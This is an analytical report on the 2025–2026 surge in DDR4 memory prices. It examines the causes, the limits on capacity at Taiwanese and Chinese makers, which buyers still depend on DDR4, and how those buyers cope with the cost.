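Prices before 2025 also weaken the plaintiffs' case, at least for DDR4. If the companies had been restricting supply together since October 2022, this had done little to raise prices two years later, when the benchmark chip cost $1.35. An agreement might still have kept prices higher after demand recovered, and the companies' internal documents may show whether there was one.

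South Korean prosecutors have opened a criminal investigation that is easy to confuse with this case. On 15 July 2026, they raided the local offices of Rambus, Montage and Renesas over alleged price-fixing of the small chips that connect processors to memory (Hsiao, 2026, *Korean prosecutors raid Rambus, Montage, and Renesas*). The investigation therefore has no direct bearing on the price of DRAM.

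### What share belongs to each cause?

Comparing DDR4 with DDR5 gives a rough idea of how much each cause contributed, though the causes overlap too much for exact shares. DDR5 uses the same factories and has many of the same buyers, but no large manufacturer was withdrawing it. Any rise they shared probably came from the general shortage, and any additional rise in DDR4 probably came from something specific to it. October 2025 is a convenient dividing line because the surge in cloud orders began to affect contract prices around then.

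| Period | Benchmark DDR4 chip | Multiple | Rise in dollars | Share of the total dollar rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March to October 2025 | $1.35 to $7.00 | 5.2 | $5.65 | 21% |
| October 2025 to November 2026 | $7.00 to $28.00 | 4.0 | $21.00 | 79% |

The phase-out and the stockpiling it set off explain most of DDR4's price rise in the first period, when it rose much faster than DDR5. The general shortage explains most of the rise in the second. Between October 2025 and September 2026, DDR5 rose to 5.5 times its earlier price, while DDR4 rose to 3.7 times. AI's share of the DDR4 rise therefore depends on whether the rise is measured in dollars or multiples. About four-fifths of the dollar increase came in the second period, when AI was the main cause, but the price multiplied by more in the first.

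Another approach is to estimate what the chip would have cost in September 2026 without each cause. If the phase-out had not made DDR4 scarcer, and DDR4 had cost the same per gigabit as DDR5, the chip would have cost $24 instead of $26. The phase-out would then account for only $2, or somewhat more if DDR4 would otherwise have stayed cheaper than DDR5, as it was until mid-2025. If DDR5 had stayed at its October 2025 price and DDR4 had kept its 61% premium, the chip would have cost $7, so the general shortage would account for $19.

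These figures are too simple in two ways. First, if manufacturers had kept making more DDR4, they would have made less DDR5, and DDR5 would have cost more. Second, the general shortage was due partly to AI and partly to a small number of cautious suppliers, some ordinary replacement of servers and, if the plaintiffs are right, an unlawful agreement. AI raised demand, while these suppliers determined how much extra memory reached the market, so it makes little sense to give each a separate percentage. The effects of tariffs and hoarding can't be measured separately, though both were probably small by 2026.

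By the same method, most of the 24% rise appears to be due to AI. DDR4 rose by $5 between June and September 2026, from $21 to $26. If it had risen by 20%, like DDR5, it would have gained $4.20, or 84% of the increase. Comparing DDR4 with all DRAM gives a lower share. TrendForce's figure of 24.5% for DRAM revenue growth and Counterpoint's figure of 4% for shipment growth imply that the average DRAM price rose by about 20% from the second quarter to the third, while the DDR4 chip's quarterly average rose by 32%. The general rise would then account for a little over 60% of the DDR4 increase. The 84% is probably more accurate, because price ceilings in long-term agreements hold down the average for all DRAM. Some of the remaining 16% may also be due to AI, since makers of data-centre drives were buying DDR4 too.

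## Can the remaining makers of DDR4 fill the gap?

The remaining makers of DDR4 can fill only a small part of the gap before 2028. Three Taiwanese companies, Nanya, Winbond and PSMC, have taken on many of the customers that the largest manufacturers dropped, but their factories are small and have little room to grow. CXMT in China is big enough to make a difference, but it has moved most of its capacity to newer memory and sells very little outside China.

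### How big are they?

The table shows DRAM revenue for the third quarter of 2026.

| Company | Revenue | Change on the quarter before | Share of the market |
|---|---|---|---|
| Samsung | $72.8 billion | +19.4% | 37.8% |
| SK hynix | $55.3 billion | +43.4% | 28.7% |
| Micron | $39.8 billion | +10.4% | 20.6% |
| CXMT | $17.8 billion | +19.3% (in yuan) | about 9% |
| Nanya | $4.18 billion | +59.9% | 2.2% |
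| Winbond | $1.49 billion | +48.9% | 0.8% |
| PSMC | $0.20 billion | +74.2% | 0.1% |

CXMT's revenue and share are from The Korea Times' *China's memory makers are catching up. What happens when they do?* (2026), and its growth rate is from The Standard's *China's CXMT reports quarterly profit after Asia's biggest IPO this year* (2026). The other figures are TrendForce's, as reported by udn.

The three Taiwanese companies had combined revenue of $5.87 billion, while the three largest manufacturers had almost 29 times as much. A year earlier, according to TrendForce (2025), Nanya, Winbond and PSMC had revenue of $627 million, $222 million and $33 million. Their combined revenue has grown to 6.7 times that level, but their share of the market has risen only from about 2% to 3%, because other manufacturers' revenue also rose sharply.

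The difference between Nanya and Micron is smaller in DDR4 alone. Nanya's revenue from all its products was about $970 million over two quarters in mid-2025, and Micron's revenue from DDR4 was probably $200–600 million over roughly the same period, so Nanya may already have been selling as much DDR4 as Micron.

Nanya is the largest of the three. *長鑫存儲擴產DRAM的戰略目標是什麼？* (洪, 2026) puts Nanya's capacity at 60,000 wafers a month. The company makes DDR3, DDR4 (including 8Gb chips like the benchmark) and some DDR5.

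Winbond's DRAM business grew in late 2025 mainly by selling 4Gb DDR4 chips, which suit televisions and network equipment better than PCs. TrendForce's *Taiwan DRAM Makers Reportedly Eye 20-50% Q4 Contract Price Hikes* (2025) cites a report that Winbond had also added lines for 8Gb chips. The company's total quarterly revenue of NT$82.3 billion (about $2.6 billion) is much higher than the figure in the table because it includes flash memory and subsidiaries such as the chip designer Nuvoton.

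PSMC mainly makes chips that other companies design and sell, but the $200 million covers only its own consumer DRAM. When TrendForce includes the DRAM that PSMC makes for others, growth for the quarter falls from 74.2% to 47%. PSMC had no 8Gb DDR4 chip of its own in volume production when the benchmark rose 24%. It began small-scale production on a new process called OneX in June 2026, according to 聯合新聞網's *力積電代工價漲45% 公司朝向「AI Foundry」全面轉型*, and in July it expected its first 8Gb DDR4 chips by the end of the year.

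### Most of the growth came from higher prices

Nanya's memory shipments fell by a mid-single-digit percentage from the second quarter of 2026 to the third, while its revenue in Taiwan dollars rose 61.9%, according to 聯合新聞網's *南亞科Q3每股狂賺25.4元、賺進逾2.5個股本 毛利率85.7%雙創新高*. If shipments fell 5%, the average price rose about 70% (1.619 ÷ 0.95 = 1.70). Nanya said only that the price had risen by more than 60%.

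That is more than twice the 32% rise in the benchmark chip's quarterly average. The company's president, 李培瑛, said some cheap supply contracts from 2025 had expired at the end of June, so those customers moved to current prices in July. Their prices rose by much more than the 24% reported in headlines.

Shipments fell because Nanya had been running down its stock in earlier quarters, selling more memory than it produced. TrendForce found that shipments had grown by a low-teens percentage in the last quarter of 2025, while the price rose by 30% or more.

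Winbond has not grown much in volume either. Its DRAM factory in Kaohsiung, in southern Taiwan, had a capacity of about 15,000 wafers a month in November 2025 and about 16,000 in the third quarter of 2026. Winbond also gets more memory from each wafer because it has moved production from older processes to a 20-nanometre one. That process accounted for 37% of its DRAM revenue in the third quarter of 2025 and 66% a year later, according to 魏's *華邦電Q3記憶體毛利率高達51% 估明年是健康的一年* and 聯合新聞網's *華邦電第三季毛利率衝70.6% EPS達7.58元、前三季賺15.32元*. Neither change comes close to explaining a 6.7-fold increase in revenue.

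PSMC's total wafer shipments fell slightly from the second quarter to the third because it was moving equipment between factories. 聯合新聞網's *力積電法說會／第3季獲利近翻倍、每股賺1.38元 稼動率衝97%* reports that PSMC was using 97% of its capacity, up from 87%, so it had almost no idle capacity left.

### Why does new capacity take so long?

The three companies' main projects are as follows.

| Project | Planned capacity or gain | Timetable |
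|---|---|---|
| Winbond, Kaohsiung Module A | from 16,000 to 24,000 wafers a month | end of 2026 |
| PSMC, own 8Gb DDR4 | no figure | first chips by the end of 2026, volume production in 2027 |
| Nanya, new factory | 30,000 wafers a month, later up to 50,000 | first wafers in late 2027, 30,000 by the end of 2028, 50,000 in 2030 |
| PSMC, 1P process from Micron | 2.5 times as many chips per wafer | volume production in mid-2028 |
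| Winbond, Kaohsiung Module B | 50,000–60,000 wafers a month | small shipments in late 2029, full output in 2030 or 2031 |

Only the first two can affect supply before late 2027, and expansion at Module A has already been slow. In November 2025, 聯合新聞網's *華邦電斥資逾400億 擴充DRAM和Flash產能* reported that Winbond would raise capacity there to 24,000–25,000 wafers a month and introduce a 16-nanometre process, together doubling its bit output. About ten months later, it had added around 1,000 wafers a month. Winbond still expected to reach 24,000 by the end of 2026 and stay there through 2028, according to NOWnews' *華邦電法說會登場！Q3賺354億、EPS 7.58元 再砸731億擴建高雄廠* (2026). The 16-nanometre process should not contribute much revenue until 2027.

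Any larger increase needs a new cleanroom. Winbond plans to break ground on Module B on 29 December 2026, and 聯合新聞網's *「記憶體價格Q4續漲」 華邦電陳沛銘：消費電子轉弱、AI應用仍強* (2026) puts full output in 2031, a year later than NOWnews does. Money isn't the obstacle, because the NT$73.2 billion the board approved for the building, its utilities and some early equipment orders equals about two quarters of profit at Winbond's third-quarter rate.

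Nanya's building is further along, but the company still has to install and test the equipment. It expects to start moving machines in during the first quarter of 2027 and to process its first wafers there in the fourth quarter. Until then, it expects shipments to stay flat, according to 聯合新聞網's *南亞科法說會／第4季售價續看漲 李培瑛：毛利率仍有上升空間*.

PSMC sold its Tongluo factory to Micron for $1.8 billion in the middle of the shortage, and the sale closed in March 2026. PSMC has been moving the equipment back to Hsinchu, where it had run out of cleanroom space by October, 聯合新聞網 reported. It wants to add a small factory with a capacity of 20,000–40,000 wafers a month within three to five years, but it was still comparing sites in Taiwan, Singapore and Japan.

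In the meantime, PSMC can get more chips out of each wafer, which is the purpose of its licence from Micron. The licensed process, 1P, yields 2.5 times as many chips per wafer as PSMC's main existing process, according to 聯合新聞網's *力積電法說會／AI轉型起跑 記憶體、邏輯、3D AI Foundry 成三支柱*. A line running 10,000 wafers a month would then produce as many chips as 25,000 wafers do now, with extra floor space needed only for the new machines. PSMC expects to have the equipment by the end of March 2027 and to reach volume production in mid-2028, after more than a year of development and trial production.

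A new process takes that long partly because many of the first chips don't work. CXMT needed about nine months to raise its previous process's yield (the share of chips on a wafer that work) from around 80% to 90%. Analysts expect its latest process to take 12 to 18 months to reach the same yield, according to 聯合新聞網's *長鑫DRAM產量大躍進 第五代技術平台裸晶數量提升50% 有助擴大市占* (2026). Customers then have to test the new chip in their own products before they order it in volume. They were still testing PSMC's OneX chips in July. Even on a mature line, a wafer spends months in the factory. When PSMC raised its memory wafer prices by 45% in July, it expected the first wafers at the new price to come out in November.

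Makers that build new DDR4 factories also risk investing in a product in decline. *CXMT IPO*, by leonliao, quotes figures from CXMT's prospectus in which DDR4 fell from 64% to 27% of DDR memory between 2023 and 2025, while DDR5 rose from 32% to 71%. These figures must cover the whole market, since CXMT was not selling DDR5 on that scale in 2023. A factory that opens in 2029 can't count on enough DDR4 orders to use its full capacity.

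The companies seem to agree. Nanya says it will expand its new factory mainly for AI projects under long-term contracts. PSMC wants customers to finance 30–60% of any new capacity by paying in advance or leasing it equipment. Some of the customers negotiating for space in Winbond's Module B want LPDDR5, the low-power relative of DDR5. Much of the new capacity may therefore never make DDR4.

Nanya's 60,000 wafers a month and Winbond's planned 24,000 add up to 84,000, about half of the roughly 160,000–170,000 a month that SK hynix alone had moved to a newer process at Wuxi by January 2026. None of the three companies' figures is for DDR4 alone.

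In September 2025, analysts quoted by Commercial Times expected the world's DDR4 capacity to fall to between a quarter and a third of its early-2025 level by the end of 2026. This forecast was probably too pessimistic, because Samsung and SK hynix kept some lines open for longer. But if it was even roughly right, the Taiwanese companies would have had to increase their DDR4 output several times over to make up the difference, and they had planned increases closer to Nanya's 50%.

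### How DDR4 took capacity from DDR3

Nanya had no new factory for that 50%, so most of it had to come from lines that were making other products. TrendForce reports that in late 2025 Nanya shifted lines on two of its processes, 20-nanometre and the newer 1B, towards DDR4 because DDR4 was more profitable.

Suppose DDR4 had been using 20,000 of Nanya's 60,000 wafers a month. Increasing DDR4 production by 50% would take 10,000 wafers from the other 40,000, so output of everything else would fall by a quarter. This would help buyers of DDR4 but hurt buyers of DDR3, without increasing the total supply of memory.

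By January 2026 DDR3 was running short. TrendForce's *DDR4 Reportedly Leads Legacy Memory Rally with Q1 Prices Up to 50%* (2026) cites a Commercial Times report that attributes the shortage to the move of capacity to DDR4 and describes an acute shortage of 2Gb DDR3 chips. DDR3 prices then rose steeply in March. Higher DDR3 prices should eventually make switching more lines to DDR4 less attractive, so converting DDR3 lines can add only a limited amount of DDR4. Winbond's president, 陳沛銘, has promised to keep supplying DDR3 to long-standing customers regardless of price.

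DDR4 now faces the same kind of competition from newer products. Nanya is developing DDR5 and custom memory for AI processors, and servers and other AI infrastructure already bring in more than 20% of its revenue. PSMC uses its DRAM lines to make silicon capacitors, which go into AI chip packages. Its chairman expects the industry to need 30,000–50,000 wafers of them a month from the second half of 2027. PSMC could make at most about 10,000 a month, and doing so would reduce its DRAM output. Winbond looks the most committed to older memory. World Journal's *集邦新報告：需求不明 DRAM合約價漲勢 明年估將收斂* reports that the company will concentrate on DDR4 and LPDDR4 in 2027.

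### Could CXMT supply more?

CXMT could relieve the shortage if it wanted to. It had capacity for 280,000–300,000 wafers a month in September 2026 and planned to reach about 350,000 by the end of the year, close to Micron's 385,000. Moving a tenth of CXMT's planned capacity to DDR4 would add 35,000 wafers a month, more than Winbond's planned output at Module A.

CXMT has mostly planned to cut its DDR4 capacity. *CXMT deepens DDR4 retrenchment; Nanya draws interest from US cloud giants* (Han and Li, December 2025) reported that the company was lowering its planned DDR4 capacity for the end of 2026 from an earlier figure of 20,000, presumably wafers a month. Even the earlier figure would have been less than 6% of its total capacity. CXMT has little reason to make more DDR4, because it can sell all the newer memory it makes. Its president said at a briefing on 17 November 2026 that DDR5 was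 still in short supply, according to DIGITIMES's *長鑫看好邊緣AI領跑 定調記憶體「企業級＋終端」雙輪驅動* (2026).

In the spring, 洪 reports, Morgan Stanley concluded that the DDR4 shortage was easing because of a change in GigaDevice's budget. GigaDevice, a chip designer for which CXMT still makes DDR4, had raised its budget for dealings with CXMT from 1.2 billion yuan in 2025 to 5.7 billion in 2026. Most of the increase reflected higher prices, but the bank also saw double-digit growth in the amount of DDR4. The benchmark chip's price then went from $16 in April to $28 in November, so any extra supply was too small to keep it from rising.

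The budget for 2026 has since grown again, to 7.85 billion yuan, according to 长鑫科技's *增加2026年度日常关联交易预计额度及预计2027年1-4月日常关联交易额度公告* (2026), a filing by CXMT's listed parent company. The two companies had used 3.6 billion by the end of August, or about 450 million a month. That leaves more than a billion a month for September to December, 2.4 times the earlier rate.

CXMT attributes the increase to rising prices, but the benchmark's average from September to November was only about 1.5 times its average for the first eight months. The rest of the increase could be for extra chips, or it could be spare room, because the figure is a spending limit that GigaDevice may not reach. Either way, this is a minor business for CXMT, since a billion yuan a month is less than 3% of its third-quarter revenue.

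CXMT has done more to fill the gap in LPDDR4X, the low-power memory in cheaper phones. TrendForce's *CXMT* reports that the company became the largest supplier of LPDDR4X as Korean and American manufacturers cut production. That helps phone makers but not buyers of ordinary DDR4.

CXMT earned only 3% of its 2025 revenue outside mainland China and Hong Kong, according to Yicai Global's *CXMT's USD4.3 Billion IPO Could Be Star Market's Second-Largest*. It is also no longer the cheap alternative it was in 2024. A trader in Shenzhen's electronics market told Yicai that CXMT's products cost at least as much as Samsung's of the same capacity.

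The US Defense Department's list of companies that it links to China's military deters foreign customers from buying from CXMT more than US export controls do. The department put CXMT on the list in January 2025 and kept it there in June 2026. CXMT denies any military connection and sued in August to have its name removed. The export controls keep CXMT from buying extreme-ultraviolet machines, which makes its newest processes harder to develop, but manufacturers don't need those machines for DDR4.

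The list doesn't forbid private companies from buying from CXMT. From 2027, however, the Defense Department cannot buy listed companies' products, even through third parties, according to Zhang and Tao's *CXMT sues US Defense Department over blacklist to protect business interests* (2026). A computer maker with military customers therefore has a reason to avoid CXMT chips, and others may worry about stricter rules later. Engadget's *Apple reportedly testing RAM chips from US-blocked Chinese company* reports that Apple has tested CXMT memory for devices it sells in China, but lobbied the White House for approval first.

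Even without the list, CXMT would have little to export for now. It wants to enter the US market, but Chinese demand is taking up its capacity, according to a Reuters report in 聯合新聞網's *傳字節與長鑫合作 5年內狂買2265億記憶體*. ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese parent, alone signed a five-year agreement with CXMT worth more than $7 billion. CXMT is building factories that could double its capacity to about 600,000 wafers a month.

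Those factories could help buyers elsewhere even without exporting chips. When a Chinese company buys from CXMT instead of Samsung, Samsung has more left for its other customers. Laila Khawaja of the research firm Gavekal Technologies told The Korea Times that Chinese suppliers can influence world prices through their gains at home. The effect on DDR4 is likely to be weak, because the memory this frees up will mostly be DDR5.

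## Who still depends on DDR4?

Makers of data-centre drives, network equipment, industrial computers and cars still need DDR4, and demand from most of them held up in 2026 despite the price. Television and set-top box makers also need it, but their demand was weak. Owners of older servers and PCs can often put off buying it. Almost all of these devices contain a processor or controller chip that does not work with DDR5.

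### Enterprise SSDs

Enterprise SSDs, the solid-state drives used in data centres, store data in NAND flash, but many also contain DRAM, which holds a table of where each piece of data is. A drive cannot overwrite flash cells in place, so when a server changes a file, the drive writes the new version to an empty area and updates the table. It also consults the table for every read, and keeping a copy in DRAM makes these lookups fast.

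According to Micron, the drive divides its capacity into 4 KB blocks, and the table needs a 4-byte entry for each block's location. A drive therefore needs roughly 1 GB of DRAM for every 1 TB of flash.

One real example is a 7.68 TB drive from the Chinese company DapuStor, which TechPowerUp lists as having ten 8Gb DDR4 chips made by Nanya. The rule calls for 7.68 GB, or eight chips. The other two probably hold error-checking data, as the extra chips on a server module do. At the benchmark contract price, the ten chips would have cost:

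- $13.50 in March 2025 (10 × $1.35)
- $210 in June 2026 (10 × $21)
- $260 in September 2026 (10 × $26)

The 24% rise added about $50 to the cost of one drive. This figure is approximate because the drive uses the 512M x 16 version of the chip, which DRAMeXchange prices separately.

Some drives don't follow the rule, and some don't use DDR4. TechInsights' *Deep Dive Teardown of the Kioxia PM7-R KPM7XRUG3T84 SSD* found 6 GB of DDR4 in a 3.84 TB drive, while its *Deep Dive Teardown of the Kioxia XD6 KXD6CRJJ3T84 SSD* found only 2 GB of LPDDR4 in another of the same capacity.

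The largest drives depart furthest from it. Manufacturers are moving towards models of 122 TB and 245 TB, according to Evertiq's *AI server build-outs drive NAND revenue up 23.8% in 4Q25* (2026). These use QLC flash, which stores four bits per cell. It costs less per terabyte than other flash but wears out sooner. Drive makers can shrink the table by using larger blocks, as these estimates for a 122 TB drive show.

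| Block size | DRAM needed | 8Gb chips | Cost at $26 a chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 KB | 122 GB | 976 | about $25,400 |
| 16 KB | 30.5 GB | 244 | about $6,300 |
| 64 KB | 7.6 GB | 61 | about $1,600 |

Larger blocks can make the flash wear out faster. If a server changes 4 KB of data in a 16 KB block, the drive has to read the whole block and write all 16 KB back, so in the worst case the flash wears out four times as fast. Micron recorded the writes that databases, file systems and other software made over 20 minutes and calculated the effect. With 16 KB blocks, the drive generally wrote less than 5% more data than necessary, because most of the data arrived in large pieces. The main exception was a storage system's metadata (its records about the files it holds), for which the drive wrote 2.35 times as much as necessary. For most uses, then, a large drive can work with a quarter of the DRAM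 that the rule suggests.

Drive makers can't simply switch to DDR5, because a drive's controller chip determines which type of memory it can use. Marvell's Bravera SC5 controller, made for PCIe 5.0 drives, works with DDR4 or LPDDR4X. Its PCIe 6.0 successor has a DDR5 interface, but Marvell didn't expect to ship samples until the last quarter of 2026. Drive makers then have to design products around the new controller, and data-centre customers have to test them. In the meantime, every drive built with the older controller needs DDR4 or LPDDR4X.

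AI data centres therefore buy DDR4 even though their new servers mostly use DDR5. Under the usual rule, 1,000 TB of drives contain about 1,000 GB of DRAM. If that DRAM is DDR4, it takes about 1,000 8Gb chips, worth $26,000 at September's price. AI services need these drives to store the documents they search and intermediate results that don't fit in a GPU's own memory. A shortage of hard disks has also led some buyers to choose SSDs.

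TrendForce expected data centres to need over 80% more enterprise SSD capacity in 2026 than in 2025, according to udn's *集邦：AI Server增量需求支撐第4季記憶體合約價漲勢*. DRAM demand from SSDs probably grew by between 20% and 80%. The lower figure assumes that all the extra capacity came from drives with 16 KB blocks, which need a quarter as much DRAM, and that the rest kept to the 1-to-1,000 rule. TrendForce nevertheless named SSD makers as the main source of new demand for consumer DRAM in the fourth quarter, particularly because it had raised its outlook for QLC drives.

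Revenue probably overstates this growth because prices were rising too. The five largest suppliers sold $9.9 billion of enterprise SSDs in the last quarter of 2025, according to I-Connect007's *Global Top Five Enterprise SSD Vendors Post Over 50% QoQ Revenue Growth*. TrendForce's *1Q26 Revenue Ranking among Enterprise SSD Suppliers* puts revenue above $20 billion in the first quarter of 2026. TrendForce had forecast that NAND flash prices would rise 85–90% that quarter, which would account for most of the increase.

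A DRAM shortage was also limiting the supply of small, fast enterprise SSDs, TrendForce reported in July 2026. Many buyers had seen this risk in late 2025 and turned to Samsung because it makes both the flash and the DRAM for its drives. A drive maker that can't get $260 worth of DDR4 can't deliver the drive, so it has good reason to pay more for the memory.

### Routers and other network equipment

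A router or network switch uses DRAM to run its software, store its list of routes and hold data waiting to be sent. To move a model from DDR4 to DDR5, the manufacturer would need a different processor, a new circuit board and adapted software. A telecoms operator would then usually test the new model on its own network before giving it to customers.

Counterpoint Research (2026) estimated in February that memory had risen in a year from about 3% of the cost of parts in cheap and mid-range home routers to more than 20%. Memory prices for broadband equipment had risen almost sevenfold in nine months, while smartphone memory prices had tripled. The sevenfold rise is consistent with memory's larger share of the cost. If memory made up $3.50 of every $100 of parts, a sevenfold rise would bring it to $24.50 and the total to $121. Memory would then be 20% of the total, and the router would cost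 about a fifth more to build.

Counterpoint Research expected expensive and scarce memory to slow new broadband installations. Operators need a router for each new customer, but they can delay an expansion or leave old routers in place for another year. Demand for home equipment is therefore probably more sensitive to price than demand from data centres, which need switches to connect the servers they are installing.

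TrendForce attributed strong demand from network equipment makers in the second half of 2026 to AI infrastructure. It did not separate data-centre switches from home routers, so strong demand across the group may hide weak demand for the cheapest devices.

### Industrial computers

Industrial computers run factory machines, medical scanners, ticket barriers and similar equipment. Like PCs, they use DRAM, but manufacturers often sell the same model for ten years or more, and customers may keep it in service for longer. A manufacturer that launched a DDR4 model in 2020 and planned to make it for ten years needs DDR4 until 2030, plus a stock for repairs.

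Even replacing one company's DDR4 chip with another's is slow, because the equipment maker has to check that the new chip works reliably across the machine's full temperature range and may have to repeat safety tests or inform a regulator. Changing to DDR5 also requires a new processor and circuit board, so the maker would effectively be developing and approving a new machine.

Suppliers are still developing DDR4 for these customers. In December 2025, 13 years after JEDEC published the standard, Winbond launched a new 8Gb chip for uses including industrial PCs and other long-lived equipment, and it was working on a 16Gb version (Winbond, 2025). Micron's Virginia factory serves similar customers.

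There is less evidence about how industrial demand changed in 2026. In *How AI Broke the Memory Market*, written for the circuit-design software company Altium, Fleischer (2026) warned of longer delivery times and a greater risk of discontinued parts for equipment that uses DDR3 and early DDR4. That warning concerns supply more than demand. The long production lives of industrial equipment suggest that orders were fairly steady, apart from any stockpiling.

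### Cars

Cars use DRAM mainly in the cockpit, for screens and navigation, and in driver-assistance systems, which process images from cameras and other sensors. Bouchaud and S (2025), analysts at S&P Global, estimate that in 2025 the smallest class of car contained about $24 of DRAM on average, and a premium car with advanced features more than $150. Much of the DRAM in cars is LPDDR4, which cannot replace DDR4 but is made on the same ageing production lines.

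A carmaker chooses the processor years before the car goes on sale, and the processor determines which memory the car uses. S&P Global (2026) reports that cockpit and driver-assistance systems designed several years ago will stay in production until 2027 or 2028. Carmakers that moved early to processors with LPDDR5 are less exposed to the shortage. When Bouchaud and S made their forecast, all ten of the most common cockpit designs for 2028 and eight of the top ten driver-assistance designs were still due to use DDR4 or LPDDR4. They thought two years was enough to redesign these systems if processor suppliers, parts makers and carmakers all acted quickly.

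They also expected supplies of old memory for cars to dry up from 2028, whatever carmakers were willing to pay, which now looks too pessimistic. Counterpoint Research's *Memory Crisis in the Automotive Industry* (2026) reports that no supplier has given a firm end date and that Micron has publicly committed to continuing. But Samsung's production for cars may last only until early 2027, and SK hynix has announced no plans for it beyond 2026.

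Cars account for a low single-digit percentage of DRAM revenue, according to an estimate by the bank UBS cited by ArcaMax. *Global auto parts makers camp out in Korea* (Chea, 2026) gives a much higher figure, about 10% of the three largest manufacturers' production. Revenue figures make a share that large unlikely. The industry sold about $41 billion of DRAM in the third quarter of 2025, and the world builds roughly 22 million cars a quarter. A 10% share would mean more than $180 of DRAM in the average car, more than many premium models contained.

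Even so, parts makers were anxious about supply. Chea reports that in early 2026, executives from overseas companies were waiting near Samsung's and SK hynix's factories in South Korea to press for more car memory. Carmakers typically held about 150 days of stock, which delayed the effect on production. By May, S&P Global found that they could still get supplies if they accepted higher prices.

Most carmakers could afford to pay more for memory. If prices quadruple, a car with $24 of memory costs $72 more to build, and one with $150 of memory costs $450 more. Neither increase is a large share of a car's price, and without the memory the carmaker may have no car to sell. The cost is still considerable for a large supplier. In November, an executive at the German parts maker Bosch said DDR memory prices had added about €2 billion to the group's costs worldwide, according to Yicai Global's *Rising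 Memory, Chip Prices Eat Into China's Auto Industry Profits*.

TrendForce described car demand as relatively strong in July, but Yicai Global reports that retail car sales in China were 22.3% lower in the first ten months of 2026 than a year earlier. More memory in each car may have made up for some of that fall. Stockpiling would also have kept memory orders high for a while.

### Televisions and set-top boxes

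A television or set-top box uses DRAM to hold its menus, its apps and the video frames it is decoding. Its processor determines which type of memory it can use, as a router's does. The maker could choose a DDR5 processor for its next model, but these products compete on price, and a more expensive processor could cancel out any saving on memory. DDR3 was no cheaper in July 2026, when it cost $3.19 per gigabit, compared with $3.00 for the benchmark DDR4 chip, according to Club386's *DDR4 RAM prices expected to soar by over 50%*.

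TrendForce's *Memory Makers Prioritize Server Applications* (2026) found that makers of consumer devices were willing to pay more in the first quarter to get priority on supply and avoid later shortages. By the second quarter, the memory in some products cost more than the finished product sold for, and buying had slowed slightly, according to I-Connect007's *AI Server Demand to Drive Memory Contract Price Increases in 2Q26*. In July, TrendForce described demand for memory in televisions and set-top boxes as weak.

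These companies still bought some DDR4. Orders moved to Taiwanese suppliers as the large memory manufacturers withdrew, so Nanya or Winbond could receive more orders for television memory even while television makers bought less in total.

### Servers of earlier generations

Servers with processors such as Intel's third-generation Xeon Scalable or AMD's EPYC 7003 series use DDR4 memory. Their owners need more of it when they replace a faulty module or upgrade a machine. Moving to DDR5 usually means buying a new server.

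A server with 512 GB of DDR4 needs 576 of the 8Gb chips, including those for error checking. At the benchmark price, the chips alone would have cost about $12,100 in June 2026 and $15,000 in September. A data centre with thousands of such servers may need as much DDR4 for a modest upgrade as a small electronics company uses in a year.

In mid-2025, manufacturers served cloud companies first. TrendForce reported that these companies had placed repeated orders for server DDR4, leaving less for PCs and consumer devices. It described DDR4 as standard in new AI data centres, which is surprising because new servers were already moving to DDR5. More of the orders were probably for existing types of server.

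TrendForce expected this demand to ease during 2026 as more servers used DDR5. It probably did, since TrendForce's mid-2026 reports described drives and network equipment as the main users of DDR4-type memory and focused mainly on newer modules when describing growth in server memory. But servers can run for many years, so companies should still need DDR4 for repairs well after they stop buying new DDR4 machines.

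### PCs on AM4 and LGA 1700

Desktop PCs built on AMD's AM4 processor socket use only DDR4. Those built on Intel's LGA 1700 socket, which fits 12th to 14th generation Core processors, use either DDR4 or DDR5, depending on the motherboard.

DDR4 was still the cheaper choice in shops. An AM4 owner who kept using DDR4 avoided buying a new motherboard and processor, and someone building a new PC could save $247 on a 32 GB kit by choosing DDR4, at August's average prices.

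That saving kept the older platforms in use. Notebookcheck reports that motherboard makers kept releasing new models for AM4 and LGA 1700, so people could still build DDR4 computers around processors such as AMD's Ryzen 5000 series. Club386, citing DIGITIMES, attributes demand for 16Gb DDR4 chips in July 2026 to PC users who were keeping their DDR4 processors. Expensive DDR5 therefore increased demand for DDR4, which then became more expensive too.

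In August 2025, TrendForce found that many large PC makers could not get enough DDR4, so they were making fewer DDR4 models and more DDR5 ones. They can switch memory in new models, but someone with an AM4 motherboard has to buy DDR4, replace much of the computer or do without an upgrade. Many will do without, so demand from these owners is probably less reliable than demand from drive makers.

### Which buyers set the price?

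When a product is scarce, its price depends on the buyers who are competing for the last available units. Suppose drive makers want 50 chips and would pay up to $50 each, while television makers want another 50 but can pay no more than $15:

- With 100 chips for sale, the manufacturer can't charge more than $15 without leaving some unsold.
- With 60 chips, ten are still left over for television makers, so the price stays at about $15.
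- With 45 chips, drive makers have to compete with each other and the price can rise towards $50.

In the last case, television makers could halve their demand without affecting the price. But if drive makers wanted ten fewer chips, five would be left over, and the price would drop back to $15.

The DDR4 market in 2026 seems to have moved towards the third case. Television and set-top box makers bought less, yet prices rose. According to Club386, Taiwanese manufacturers raised contract prices for 8Gb DDR4 by as much as 50% in the third quarter, more than Samsung was asking, mainly because of enterprise SSDs. The benchmark, which measures what PC makers pay, rose by 24% even though the PC market was weak. A manufacturer that can sell DDR4 to drive makers has little reason to offer PC makers a low price.

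Demand from carmakers also held up, but it is less likely to have set the price. S&P Global (2026) estimates that automotive DDR4 and LPDDR4 prices rose about 70% in the year to early 2026, while the benchmark chip's price rose more than eightfold over roughly the same period. Carmakers were evidently paying on very different terms, and they buy too little memory to affect prices across the whole market.

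Buyers with less money still had some influence. TrendForce expected consumer DRAM prices to rise more slowly in the fourth quarter, even as drive makers wanted more chips. Buyers differ in the highest price they will accept, and some television and router makers were still in the market.

DDR4 prices depend more on data-centre orders than the memory's reputation as an old PC part suggests. On 19 November, TrendForce reported that Chinese cloud companies had cut their planned enterprise SSD purchases for 2027 by more than American companies had increased theirs, according to udn's *NAND Flash明年供需反轉*. A lasting fall in SSD orders would probably affect DDR4 prices more than another poor year for televisions.

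## What do buyers do about the cost?

Most buyers pay the higher price and offset part of it by charging more, putting less memory in their products or selling the same model for longer. The largest buyers have signed contracts that limit further increases, and a few cloud companies are reusing DDR4 from old servers. None of these measures brings memory back to its early-2025 cost. By late 2026, some buyers were putting off purchases or making fewer products.

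### What the rise does to one product

A device with four benchmark chips has 4 GB of memory. At contract prices, those chips cost:

- $6.60 in April 2025 (4 × $1.65)
- $112 in November 2026 (4 × $28)

A company that makes 100,000 of these devices a year has to absorb another $10.5 million a year or raise its prices. If the other parts have stayed at $100 per device, memory has gone from 6% to 53% of the parts bill.

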